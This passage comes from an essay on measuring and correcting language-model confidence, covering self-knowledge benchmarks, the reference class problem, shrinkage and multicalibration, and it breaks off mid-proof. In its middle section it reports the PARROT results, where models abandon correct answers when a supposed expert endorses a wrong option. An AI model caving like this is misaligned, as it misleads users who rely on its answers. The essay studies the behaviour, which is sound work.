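| Benchmark and model | Own confidence (AUROC) | Pooled confidence (AUROC) |
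|---|---|---|
| Law, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics (MATH), GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH), Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1-70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The pool won six of the seven comparisons and practically tied the other. That alone doesn't prove that models lack private self-knowledge. Averaging many opinions cancels out a lot of noise, so a pool could beat a model that had some self-knowledge.

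Moran and Whiting have a better test. They took questions that one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it couldn't, and checked whether the more confident model did better. The relation between confidence and accuracy was weak, averaging 0.04 for general knowledge and 0.07 for mathematics on a scale where 0 means no relation. Outside mathematics, it disappeared between models of similar accuracy. Confidence seems to depend on how hard a question appears to be for language models generally and on each model's own tendency to answer "yes". These tendencies carry over from one benchmark to another, but they are a poor guide to accuracy. Across the 20 models, average confidence was only weakly related to average score.

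The exception in mathematics came from models trained to reason. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they often solved it and reported whether they had succeeded. Moran and Whiting exclude this behavior because they want to measure self-knowledge that doesn't depend on doing the task. But solving the problem first gives good evidence about a disputed answer, at least in subjects where an answer can be derived.

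The legal result is the most discouraging. Gemini Flash's confidence ranked its answers slightly worse than chance, and the pool did little better. But a simple classifier that used features of the question and of Gemini's written reasoning, such as the number of hedging words, reached 0.79. The text contained information that Gemini's final "yes" or "no" didn't reflect.

### How ranking varies by subject

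A single discrimination score would hide any difference between subjects in how well a model ranks its answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured discrimination separately for several kinds of trivia, using four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 questions at seven randomness settings, for 224,000 answers in total. The study measured confidence by the average log-probability a model assigned to the tokens in its answer, so the models never had to state how confident they were.

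The study borrows its approach from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people distinguish two things from how readily they report one of them. Its main score is

information that confidence carries about correctness ÷ total uncertainty about correctness.

The score is 0 if the model's confidence gives no information about which answers are right and 1 if it gives complete information. The student's model gets 70% of its answers right overall, so the uncertainty about whether any one answer is right is 0.88 bits. If its confidence is 0.7 for every answer, that removes none of the uncertainty and the score is 0. If its confidence is 0.9 in chemistry and 0.5 in law, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.73 bits. This removes 0.15 of the 0.88 bits, for a score of 0.17.

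Science and technology was the weakest domain for all four models:

| Model | Science and technology | Best domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.35 (sports) |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.30 (pop culture) |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 0.26 | 0.33 (pop culture) |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.08 | 0.28 (pop culture) |

This finding is only about ranking, so it doesn't show that the models were least accurate or most overconfident in science. But it suggests that the same confidence score deserves different weight in different subjects. Gemma's confidence is such a poor guide to which of its science answers are right that its overall accuracy in science would be nearly as useful. These models are old and small, so the subjects affected may differ in current ones.

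Earlier versions of the study reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, in a perfect inverse ranking with Mistral the most informative. A comparison with 1,200 human judgements then showed that the automatic marker had been marking right answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence. It had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and Gemma's only from 60% to 63%. Mistral's informativeness score dropped from 0.33 to 0.21, which moved it from first to third, and Llama-3-8B Base became first.

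With the corrected marker, the inverse relation with accuracy weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other. Science and technology became the weakest domain for every model, including Gemma, whose weakest had been geography. Cacioli warns that the new labels aren't final, because 18% of the answers the corrected marker still rejects are right. An accuracy record built with the original marker would have led Mistral to yield far too readily, only because it writes in full sentences.

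### Whether firmness already follows accuracy

A model might behave sensibly under pressure without being able to describe its weaknesses. If it already kept its answers in its strong subjects and changed them in its weak ones, an accuracy record would be less useful. In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 MMLU questions from 13 subjects, once plainly and once with a sentence in which a supposed expert endorsed a wrong option. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

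Across the 22 models, those with higher accuracy on the plain questions generally went along with a smaller share of wrong claims (correlation −0.84). This comparison between models doesn't show that any one of them adjusts to its own strengths. There are also large exceptions, such as GPT-4. It was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini (72% against 65%) but abandoned 74% of its right answers for the expert's claim, while GPT-4o-mini abandoned 7%.

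For each model, the published counts also allow a comparison between questions it first got right and those it first got wrong. The last column below excludes cases where the model's wrong answer was already the one the expert endorsed.

| Model | Accuracy | Adopted the claim after a right answer | Adopted the claim after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 0.6% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 6% | 23% |
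| DeepSeek-chat | 81% | 37% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 44% | 92% | 93% |

All 22 models accepted the expert's claim more often when they had been wrong, although the difference is negligible for the smallest Qwen model. So most models' firmness depends on something related to being right, even when their statements about themselves are generic. This is an imperfect safeguard because the expert was always mistaken, so models that had been wrong were swapping one wrong answer for another. The test also presented the claim with the question, before the model had answered, which isn't quite the student's situation.

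It is harder to say whether models hold their answers more firmly in the subjects where they are more accurate. Çelebi and colleagues conclude that models comply most where they are least certain, and some of their figures fit this. In global facts, accuracy without pressure was about 57%, and models went along with 98% of the false claims. But in international law, accuracy was 85%, and models still went along with 94%. The paper presents its subject patterns as averages over all 22 models, but these follow rates match GPT-4's, and the average over all models and subjects is only 38%. The paper tabulates follow rates by subject for just five models and shows accuracy by subject only in a chart, so the relation between the two can't be computed properly.

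Even with the missing numbers, the follow rate would be a poor measure for this purpose. It counts every final answer that matches the expert's claim, including wrong answers the model had already given on its own, which make up 35 of GPT-5's 47 cases. GPT-5 will therefore tend to have a higher follow rate in subjects where it makes more mistakes, even if the expert's claim never changes its answer. The wording of the pressure also varied, with an attorney vouching for the legal answers and a physician for the medical ones, so a difference between law and medicine could come from the wording rather than the subject. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have very similar profiles across the 13 subjects, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. That could mean they share the same weak subjects, respond alike to the same wording, or both.

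Blandfort and Pawar have released data that could answer this question better. They measured accuracy and how often models abandoned right answers, using the same questions in all 57 subjects, but they don't report how closely the two are related within each model. A strong negative relation, with a model abandoning right answers less often in subjects where it is more accurate, would mean that models already do part of what an accuracy record is supposed to make them do.

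## Which class of questions the record should cover

Unlike the student's two questions, many questions have no obvious subject. Suppose a parent asks a model how many milligrams of a rarely prescribed drug to give a child who weighs 18 kilograms. The model has to recall the recommended dose per kilogram and multiply it by 18. It gives a figure, and the parent replies, "That is wrong."

This question belongs to medicine, to arithmetic, to facts about rare things and to short-answer questions. A developer who had tested the model on all four might have the following records (the numbers are invented), plus a few results from questions almost exactly like the parent's:

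| Class | Share right | Questions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 97% | 2,000 |
| Medicine | 80% | 1,000 |
| Short-answer questions | 72% | 5,000 |
| Facts about rare things | 55% | 400 |
| Children's doses of rarely prescribed drugs | 60% | 10 |

Suppose a question about a drug dose belongs to five classes in the record, and the accuracy figure for each class is correct. If the question is classed as arithmetic, the model should defend its answer firmly, but if it is classed as a rare fact, the answer needs checking before anyone measures out the drug. Correct figures therefore aren't enough to decide which class to use.

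### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of cases whose frequency is used to assign a probability to a single case. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn saw that any single case belongs to indefinitely many such classes, because it has indefinitely many properties. In one of Venn's invented examples, John Smith may belong to three classes with different survival rates: 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer.

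Sometimes one class contains another, as medicine contains questions about children's doses. The members of a narrower class resemble the case more closely, but there are fewer of them, so Venn advised narrowing the class until the numbers become too small to trust. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem in the twentieth century, similarly recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

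That advice fails when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These statistics can't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because both could be true whether nearly all consumptive English people die there or nearly all recover. Venn thought a man's lungs probably matter more than his birthplace, but admitted that this judgment came from outside the statistics. Reichenbach saw no formal solution either, and recommended collecting data on people who belong to both classes.

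The parent's question has the same difficulty. The model could get every children's dose wrong and still score 80% in medicine. A developer might reason, as Venn did about the lungs, that the model rarely multiplies wrongly, so a wrong dose probably comes from a misremembered fact. If recall and multiplication fail independently, the chance that both succeed is 0.55 × 0.97, or about 0.53. But the 55% is the model's accuracy on obscure facts of every sort, and drug doses may be easier to recall than most.

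Counts from overlapping classes can occasionally settle a case, though. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a puzzle about whether Alfred paid to enter a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Ten spectators were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred was the only Canadian scout. The three classes suggest probabilities of 1%, 90% and 67%. The counts show that he paid, although the puzzle is supposed to have no answer. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so the one person in both groups must have paid. Real test results will rarely allow this kind of deduction, but the possibility is a reason to keep the raw counts as well as the percentages.

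Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations of probability face their own variants of the reference class problem. People often treat the problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. If Hájek is right, a developer can't escape it by calling the model's confidence a degree of belief, because someone still has to decide which facts about the question should inform that belief.

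### The same problem for reliable processes

Epistemologists met a parallel difficulty in *process reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced this belief happened once, and only a *type* of process can be reliable or unreliable. Smith's process belongs to several types, including vision, judging trees by the shape of their leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window), and these differ greatly in reliability. The *generality problem* is to find which type's reliability determines whether the belief is justified.

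Conee and Feldman require a principled way to choose the relevant type of process. They compare an unexplained appeal to "the relevant type" with the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, which has no content if people decide what is suitable after seeing the winner. A developer who draws the boundaries of a domain after seeing which answers were wrong makes the same mistake. The definition of a type also must not assume that the belief is justified, as "belief based on adequate evidence" does. A domain called "questions the model understands" would have an excellent accuracy record but would be useless, because nobody could tell whether a new question belonged in it.

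Everyday types of judgment are usually too broad, because judgments of the same type can differ in reliability. A person can tell from a hasty glance that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. Ordinary observers recognize a nearby giraffe more reliably than a crocodile, which they might mistake for an alligator, though both judgments classify an animal by species. Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

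Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because it arises whenever someone defends a belief by citing the reliability of the reasoning behind it. *The specificity of the generality problem* (Conee, 2013) disputes this argument. Whoever is right, a model that holds its answer because of its accuracy record relies on this kind of defense. Calibrationism has the same problem, because a person's expected reliability depends on which type of reasoning they have in mind.

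### Choosing a class for a purpose

A developer doesn't need to find the one true class, however. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) denies that one exists. On Höltgen's account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and then turns them into a number. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably classified her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and looked up the rate. The figure applied to her, but it depended on her doctors' method, and other doctors might have used other categories.

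Höltgen uses "calibrated" more broadly than usual, for any set of predictions that adds up to the number of events that occur, even if the predictions differ. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, so people should choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the sets they care about. Höltgen therefore concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem".

The sets that matter most for decisions are those in which outcomes have equal value. A wrong dose for a child can do far more harm than a wrong release date for a film. On this view, a developer has a reason to keep a separate record for children's doses even if the model is about as accurate on them as on medicine generally. This seems to me the right way to choose, but the developer still needs enough marked answers to know that the method is calibrated on children's doses. Höltgen also accepts that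 a handful of grave decisions is too small a set to expect calibration on.

Roth and Tolbert likewise think that the problem remains for a single prediction, but they show that it shrinks when someone makes many. Suppose records by subject give the model a 0.8 chance of answering each of 500 dosage questions correctly, and records by question type give it a 0.6 chance. Whatever share the model gets right, at least one of these figures is wrong by 10 points or more, so these 500 questions are a class worth testing. Correcting the mistaken predictions on that class lowers their Brier score, and repeating the procedure eventually leaves two sets of predictions that rarely differ much.

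Roth and Tolbert roughly estimate that if both sets of predictions start with a Brier score of 0.1 or less, about 34,000 examples should bring them within 5 points of each other on 95% of cases. Collecting that many is feasible for a large developer testing a model on general questions, but not for a hospital with a few dozen marked answers about children's doses.

### Ten close questions or a thousand distant ones

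The statistics of small samples make "narrow enough" and "reliable" more precise. If a model's true accuracy in a class is *p* and a developer tests *n* randomly chosen questions, the standard error of the measured share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured share of correct answers and the true share. It is about 15.5 percentage points for ten questions at 60% accuracy, and about 1.3 points for a thousand questions at 80%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

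The model's score of six out of ten on children's doses is compatible with a true accuracy from about 31% to 83%, using a standard 95% interval. A model that was right 80% of the time would score six or lower on about one in eight ten-question tests. The low score is a reason to test more questions, but it doesn't show that the model is worse at children's doses than at medicine in general.

The record for the broad class has almost no sampling error, but its average may be wrong for the narrow class. If the true accuracy on children's doses is 70%, the medicine record is 10 points too high, but it is still a better guide than a ten-question test, which is typically off by about 14.5 points. If the true accuracy is 60%, the medicine record is 20 points too high, and the small test is slightly better on average. The number of questions needed for Reichenbach's "reliable statistics" is therefore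 not fixed. It depends on how much the narrow class differs from the broad one, which is usually what the developer is trying to find out.

### Borrowing from the broad class

The developer can avoid choosing between the two figures by combining them. *Shrinkage* pulls the rate from a small sample toward a broader average, and pulls harder the smaller the sample. Suppose the developer gives the 80% rate for medicine the weight of 20 questions. That is equivalent to starting with 16 right answers out of 20, then adding the six out of ten from the narrow class:

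(16 + 6)/(20 + 10) = 22/30 ≈ 0.73.

With 60 right out of 100, the same calculation gives 76/120, or 0.63, and the broad rate hardly matters any more.

In the standard Bayesian version of this calculation, a weight of 20 assumes that the model's true accuracies on narrow classes within medicine typically lie about 9 points from 80%. If the developer's well-measured accuracies for other parts of medicine typically differ from 80% by only 4 points, the weight should be about 99, and the estimate rises to 0.78. If they differ by 18 points, the weight should be about 4, and the estimate falls to 0.66.

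Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, defends a similar idea in philosophy. People who know a precise frequency for a broad class but not for a narrower one can often use the first to estimate the second, then base their judgment about a single case on that estimate.

The overlapping classes return at this point, because someone has to choose which broad rate to borrow. Here are the estimates for the parent's question with each possible choice, always giving the broad rate the weight of 20 questions:

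| Broad class | Its rate | Estimate after 6 right of 10 | Estimate after 60 right of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about rare things | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| Short-answer questions | 72% | 68% | 62% |
| Medicine | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| Arithmetic | 97% | 85% | 66% |

With ten narrow questions, the choice of broad class still changes the estimate by 28 points, but with a hundred the difference falls to 7. Following Reichenbach's other advice, to collect data where the classes overlap, is about as close to a solution as a developer is likely to get for a single question.

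### Ways of drawing the classes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed an ideal for reference classes that Roth and Tolbert describe as homogeneity. A class is homogeneous if no further way of dividing it would change the frequency. No list of domains will achieve this for a language model, but the ideal is a useful test of the options.

*Subject labels* are the easiest to use, because benchmarks already have them and people understand them. But they fail the test, as Conee and Feldman's animal example suggests. The label "medicine" covers both the usual adult dose of aspirin, which probably appears thousands of times in the model's training data, and the dose of a drug that hardly appears there.

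*Question type* can separate recall questions from derivation questions, or multiple-choice questions from open ones. The first distinction matters after pushback, since Hussain and Nielbo found that step-by-step reasoning helped only in subjects where the model could derive an answer. But the parent's question needs both recall and derivation, and "recall" is too broad a class by itself because it includes both capital cities and page numbers in law reports.

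*Difficulty* is closer to what the developer wants to know. Models are mostly weak in the same subjects, so the fraction of other models that get a test question right is a plausible measure of its difficulty. But the parent's question is new, and nobody has marked other models' answers to it, so the system has to guess its difficulty from the wording.

*Clusters of similar prompts* need no labels. Software turns each prompt into a list of numbers, places prompts with similar wording or meaning close together, and groups the neighbors. The clusters can cover users' actual questions, which may differ a lot from benchmark questions. But two questions about children's doses may differ only in the name of the drug and end up in the same cluster, even though the model gets one dose right and the other wrong. Höltgen cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's suspicion that people learn what counts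 as similar from successful prediction, and not the reverse. A developer should therefore judge clusters by whether accuracy differs between them on new questions, however sensible the groups look.

I would start by classifying questions by subject and question type together, adjust the accuracy estimates for small classes toward their subject's average, and split a class further only when new test questions confirm the difference. Without that confirmation, a developer will mistake chance variation for weakness in some classes. If a model were 80% accurate everywhere and someone tested it on ten questions in each of 100 classes, about 12 of the classes would score 60% or lower by chance.

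### When a correction carries over

If a domain has too few questions for its own record, a developer might borrow a correction from another domain. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* with five open models and three question sets: MMLU, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD 2.0, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

Their most successful version sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share that agreed in meaning with the most common answer as the model's confidence. It then adjusted this confidence with a curve fitted to right and wrong answers from 30% of one dataset. Another model rewrote the original answer with hedges such as "probably" to match the adjusted figure, and three small models judged how confident the result sounded. The table gives the average reduction in calibration error when a curve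 learned on one dataset was applied to each of the three:

| Curve learned on | Applied to MMLU | Applied to SQuAD 2.0 | Applied to TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every curve helped on average when used on a different dataset. Yeh and colleagues attribute the differences in how much the curves helped to each dataset's bias, meaning average confidence minus average accuracy. The models were overconfident by 33 points on both SQuAD and TruthfulQA, and a curve from either dataset worked about as well on the other as that dataset's own curve. They were overconfident by only 18 points on MMLU, and the MMLU curve was much less effective on other datasets.

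The TruthfulQA curve worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own. Yeh and colleagues suggest that a weak bias leaves little to fit a curve to, so a curve from a domain with a stronger bias in the same direction can do better. This can't be the whole explanation. SQuAD had the same average bias as TruthfulQA, yet its curve reduced the error on MMLU by only 30%, with large differences between models. When the researchers measured confidence from the wording of the original answers, MMLU's bias was even weaker, at 5 points, but its own curve reduced calibration error by 38%, compared with 22% for each borrowed curve. The borrowed curves did better on a second measure, though, which penalizes confident mistakes answer by answer. Similar average bias is a reasonable first test of whether a correction will transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

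The models were also overconfident on all three datasets, so the experiment did not test a correction where a model was underconfident. For the student's model, a correction learned from its citations would lower a confidence of 0.7 to 0.5, which is right for law. In chemistry, where the model is already underconfident, the same correction would widen the gap between confidence and accuracy from 20 points to 40.

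A developer should therefore grade some answers in the new domain before borrowing a record from another. Grading thirty would estimate the average bias with a standard error of roughly 9 points. That is too imprecise to serve as the domain's own record, but it would usually show whether a model was underconfident or was overconfident by 33 points, as these models were on SQuAD and TruthfulQA.

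## Correcting confidence group by group

Once a developer has chosen classes of questions, they can use the model's accuracy in each to correct its confidence. One correction for all questions isn't enough, because errors in different classes can cancel out, as they did for the student's model in chemistry and law. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example about the capitals of US states and citations for mathematical theorems.

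Suppose the model answers 100 questions about capitals and 100 about citations, always with 0.8 confidence, and gets 95 capitals and 65 citations right. Its overall accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, which matches its confidence, but that confidence is 15 points too low for capitals and 15 points too high for citations. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.160. If the developer changes the confidence to 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for citations, the scores for the two groups become 0.0475 and 0.2275, which average 0.1375.

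This is enough for two separate groups. But the classes in a real record overlap. The parent's question about a child's dose, for example, belonged to five classes, and a correction that suits medicine may be wrong for arithmetic.

### Calibration in every group at once

*Multicalibration* means calibration within every group in a chosen collection, where the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a standard of fairness. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. Even if that probability were right on average, the lender might turn away members who would have repaid.

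For a language model, let *f*(*x*) be the confidence attached to answer *x*, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The bias in group *g* at confidence level *v* is

Δ(*v*, *g*) = the average of *y* − *f*(*x*) over answers in *g* with *f*(*x*) = *v*.

Perfect multicalibration means that the difference between confidence and accuracy is zero at every confidence level in every group. Ordinary calibration is the special case with a single group that contains all the answers.

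Nobody can establish perfect multicalibration from a finite test, so the working definitions allow some error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a predictor α-multicalibrated if, in every group, the bias at each level is at most α once a share of up to α of the group has been set aside. Detommaso and colleagues use a version based on squared error, where P(*g*) is the group's share of all answers:

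Σ P(*v* | *g*) Δ(*v*, *g*)² < α / P(*g*), summing over confidence levels *v*.

Dividing by P(*g*) relaxes the requirement for small groups, which supply less data. With α at 0.001, a group containing half of all answers can have a typical (root-mean-square) error of up to 4.5 points, while a group containing 1% of them can have an error of up to 32 points. A developer could therefore truthfully call a model's confidence multicalibrated on children's doses when it was nearly useless there, so the error for each group is more informative than the label.

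### The patching algorithm

The usual way to get a multicalibrated predictor is to start with the model's own scores and patch them:

1. For each group and confidence level, find the bias, square it, and multiply by the share of all answers involved.
2. Take the group and level with the largest result, and replace the score of those answers with the share that were right.
3. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

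To see how this works with overlapping groups, divide the capitals and citations into well-known and obscure ones:

| | Well-known | Obscure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77 of 80 right | 18 of 20 | 95 of 100 |
| Citations | 35 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 65 of 100 |
| Both | 112 of 120 | 48 of 80 | 160 of 200 |

The developer wants calibration on capitals, citations and obscure questions. Every score starts at 0.8. The algorithm corrects the obscure questions first because their weighted error is the largest, at 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, compared with 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.011 each for capitals and citations.

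| Step | Answers corrected | Old score | New score | Brier score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| 1 | Obscure questions | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.144 |
| 2 | Capitals still at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.133 |
| 3 | Capitals now at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.124 |
| 4 | Citations now at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.121 |
| 5 | Citations still at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.120 |

The first step lowers the scores for obscure capitals from 0.8 to 0.6, which makes them worse because the model gets 90% of these questions right. The third step corrects this. In practice, the algorithm would probably stop before the fifth step, which hardly improves anything.

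Every step lowers the Brier score, even one that makes some scores worse. Suppose a patch adds Δ to the score of every answer in some set. The squared error of one answer falls by

(*y* − *f*)² − (*y* − *f* − Δ)² = 2Δ(*y* − *f*) − Δ².

The patch is chosen so that Δ is the average of *y* − *f* in the set, so the average fall is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². If the set makes up a share μ of all answers, the overall Brier score falls by μΔ², which is exactly the quantity that the algorithm maximizes. Since the Brier score can't go below zero, the patching must end. (Detommaso and colleagues round the scores to a fixed grid and cite a limit of 4/α² rounds.)

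### How many groups a developer can afford

Adding groups requires little extra data. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, the number of marked answers grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles it, although the running time rises a hundredfold. Small groups and strict tolerances require more data. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45.

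The system must also be able to tell whether a new answer belongs to a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 0.2 in another. It then rains on eight of those days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days got higher forecast chances of rain than the other city's sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance. "Citations that the model invented" is likewise a group that nobody can pick out in advance.

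The main practical danger is overfitting. A patch may rest on only a few answers that share both a group and a confidence level, so the observed rate is mostly noise. To reduce this risk, Detommaso and colleagues patch all the answers above or below a given score instead of only those exactly at it, and adjust scores along a fitted curve instead of shifting them all equally. They also stop when the error on separate answers no longer falls or the next set to patch is too small.

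### The first test on language models

Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to language model confidence, using four open models, including Mistral-7B, and six question-answering datasets. To get an initial confidence score, they showed a model a question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt was about mathematics.

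The original patching algorithm lowered the average Brier score on all six datasets, but by less than histogram binning, a simple method that ignores groups and replaces each confidence score with the accuracy at that score. The version with the three remedies did better. On MMLU, the Brier score was 0.305 before correction, 0.230 after histogram binning and 0.225 after the improved patching. The improved patching never beat histogram binning by more than about 0.005 on any dataset.

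The benefit is clearer within subjects. Detommaso and colleagues measured calibration in 16 subject areas of MMLU, using groups that a model assigned rather than the subject labels. In law, histogram binning cut the typical error from about 36 points to 22, and improved patching cut it to 9. But a single curve fitted to all the answers cut it to 10. Improved patching beat that curve in all 16 areas, usually by very little.

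### When ordinary calibration is enough

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested patching and a related family of algorithms more widely. They ran these more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 models that made predictions from tables of data, such as whether a customer would default on a loan. They also tested the algorithms on some image and language classifiers. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, and they mainly measured calibration error in the group where it was highest.

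Models that were already well calibrated overall were usually well calibrated in every group too. For simple neural networks on tables of data, the group corrections added almost nothing, except on a mortgage dataset where the networks started out worse calibrated. There the corrections reduced the worst-group error by 3 to 5 points, but the networks lost about 2% in accuracy because some of their training data was used for the correction instead.

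Group corrections helped more with images and language, where the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a small language model that classified online comments, patching cut the worst-group error from 6.0 points to 4.3, but isotonic regression, an ordinary method that fits one never-decreasing curve from score to accuracy, cut it to 3.2. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also reports that correction generally helps, but that uncorrected models sometimes have little room for improvement.

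Language models may still need group corrections. Hansen's classifiers learned to predict the same outcome that the researchers scored, and some theoretical work suggests that this kind of training tends to produce multicalibration by itself. A general-purpose language model mostly learns to write answers, not to estimate whether they are right. It makes sense to fit one curve to all the answers first, then check the worst groups and patch them only if they are still too far off.

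### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found more to correct in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. The model reasoned in writing before answering questions from MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, the trivia set TriviaQA, and PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure people and things. Its accuracy ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA.

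The researchers started from the same "True" or "False" score that Detommaso and colleagues used. They clustered each dataset's questions into 27 to 42 overlapping topics and added ten groups based on the written reasoning. Another model, Gemma4-31B, was given the reasoning but not the question or the correct answer. It answered ten yes-or-no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible, or revised an earlier claim.

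One case shows why correcting by topic wasn't enough. After that correction, the computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the model had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, it was right only 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% when it hadn't. Average confidence was about 76% in both sets, which the percentages imply contained 34 and 53 answers respectively. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, but a 40-point gap is hard to attribute to chance even with so few answers. If a user disputed one of these answers, the model would have good reason to check it if it was in the first set and to hold firm if it was in the second, but it couldn't distinguish the sets by topic-corrected confidence alone.

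The table gives the Brier scores on questions not used to fit the corrections:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Same for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

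Ordinary calibration again made the biggest difference. Correcting by topic then lowered the Brier score by a further 7–23%, and adding the reasoning groups lowered it by another 4.5–15.0%. On three of the datasets, correcting by how the model had reasoned worked better than correcting by the question's topic.

PopQA was the exception and is the best evidence here for keeping a record by topic. After ordinary calibration, the typical error in its worst topic was still 66 points. Correction by reasoning alone reduced it to 44, and correction by topic reduced it to 30. That error is still too large for a developer to rely on the model's confidence in that topic.

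Correcting by reasoning requires only that the written reasoning differ consistently between right and wrong answers, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The correction also doesn't need a large second model. When the researchers replaced the ten questions with the length of the reasoning and counts of phrases such as "perhaps" and "however", the combined correction still beat correcting by topic alone on all four datasets.

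Adding a group can make the final predictor worse, as Fedorova and colleagues show with a three-question example. The algorithm applies the patch with the largest immediate gain, which gives all three questions the same score even though their answers have different chances of being right. The result is within the tolerance, so the algorithm stops.

### Two predictors that fit the same groups

Two predictors can both be multicalibrated on the same groups and still disagree about nearly every answer. Here is a contrived example, with 100 questions in each cell:

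| Share right | Medicine | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | 50% | 90% |
| Common facts | 90% | 50% |

The model is right 70% of the time in medicine, in other subjects, on rare facts and on common facts. A predictor that always gives 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on all four groups. So is a predictor that gives the model's accuracy for each combination of subject and rarity, yet the two differ by 20 points on every question. Multicalibration on two groups therefore doesn't guarantee calibration where they overlap, and the parent's question about a rarely prescribed drug falls in the overlap between medicine and rare facts.

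Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that testing and correcting two predictors where they differ, as with the 500 dosage questions earlier, must end in near agreement if both sides accept the same data. Suppose two predictors differ by more than ε on at least a share α of cases. Divide those cases into the ones where the first predictor is higher and the ones where it is lower. At least one of these sets contains a share of α/2 or more. On that set the predictors' averages differ by at least ε, so whatever the true rate is, one of them misses it by ε/2 or more. Patching that predictor lowers its Brier score by at least

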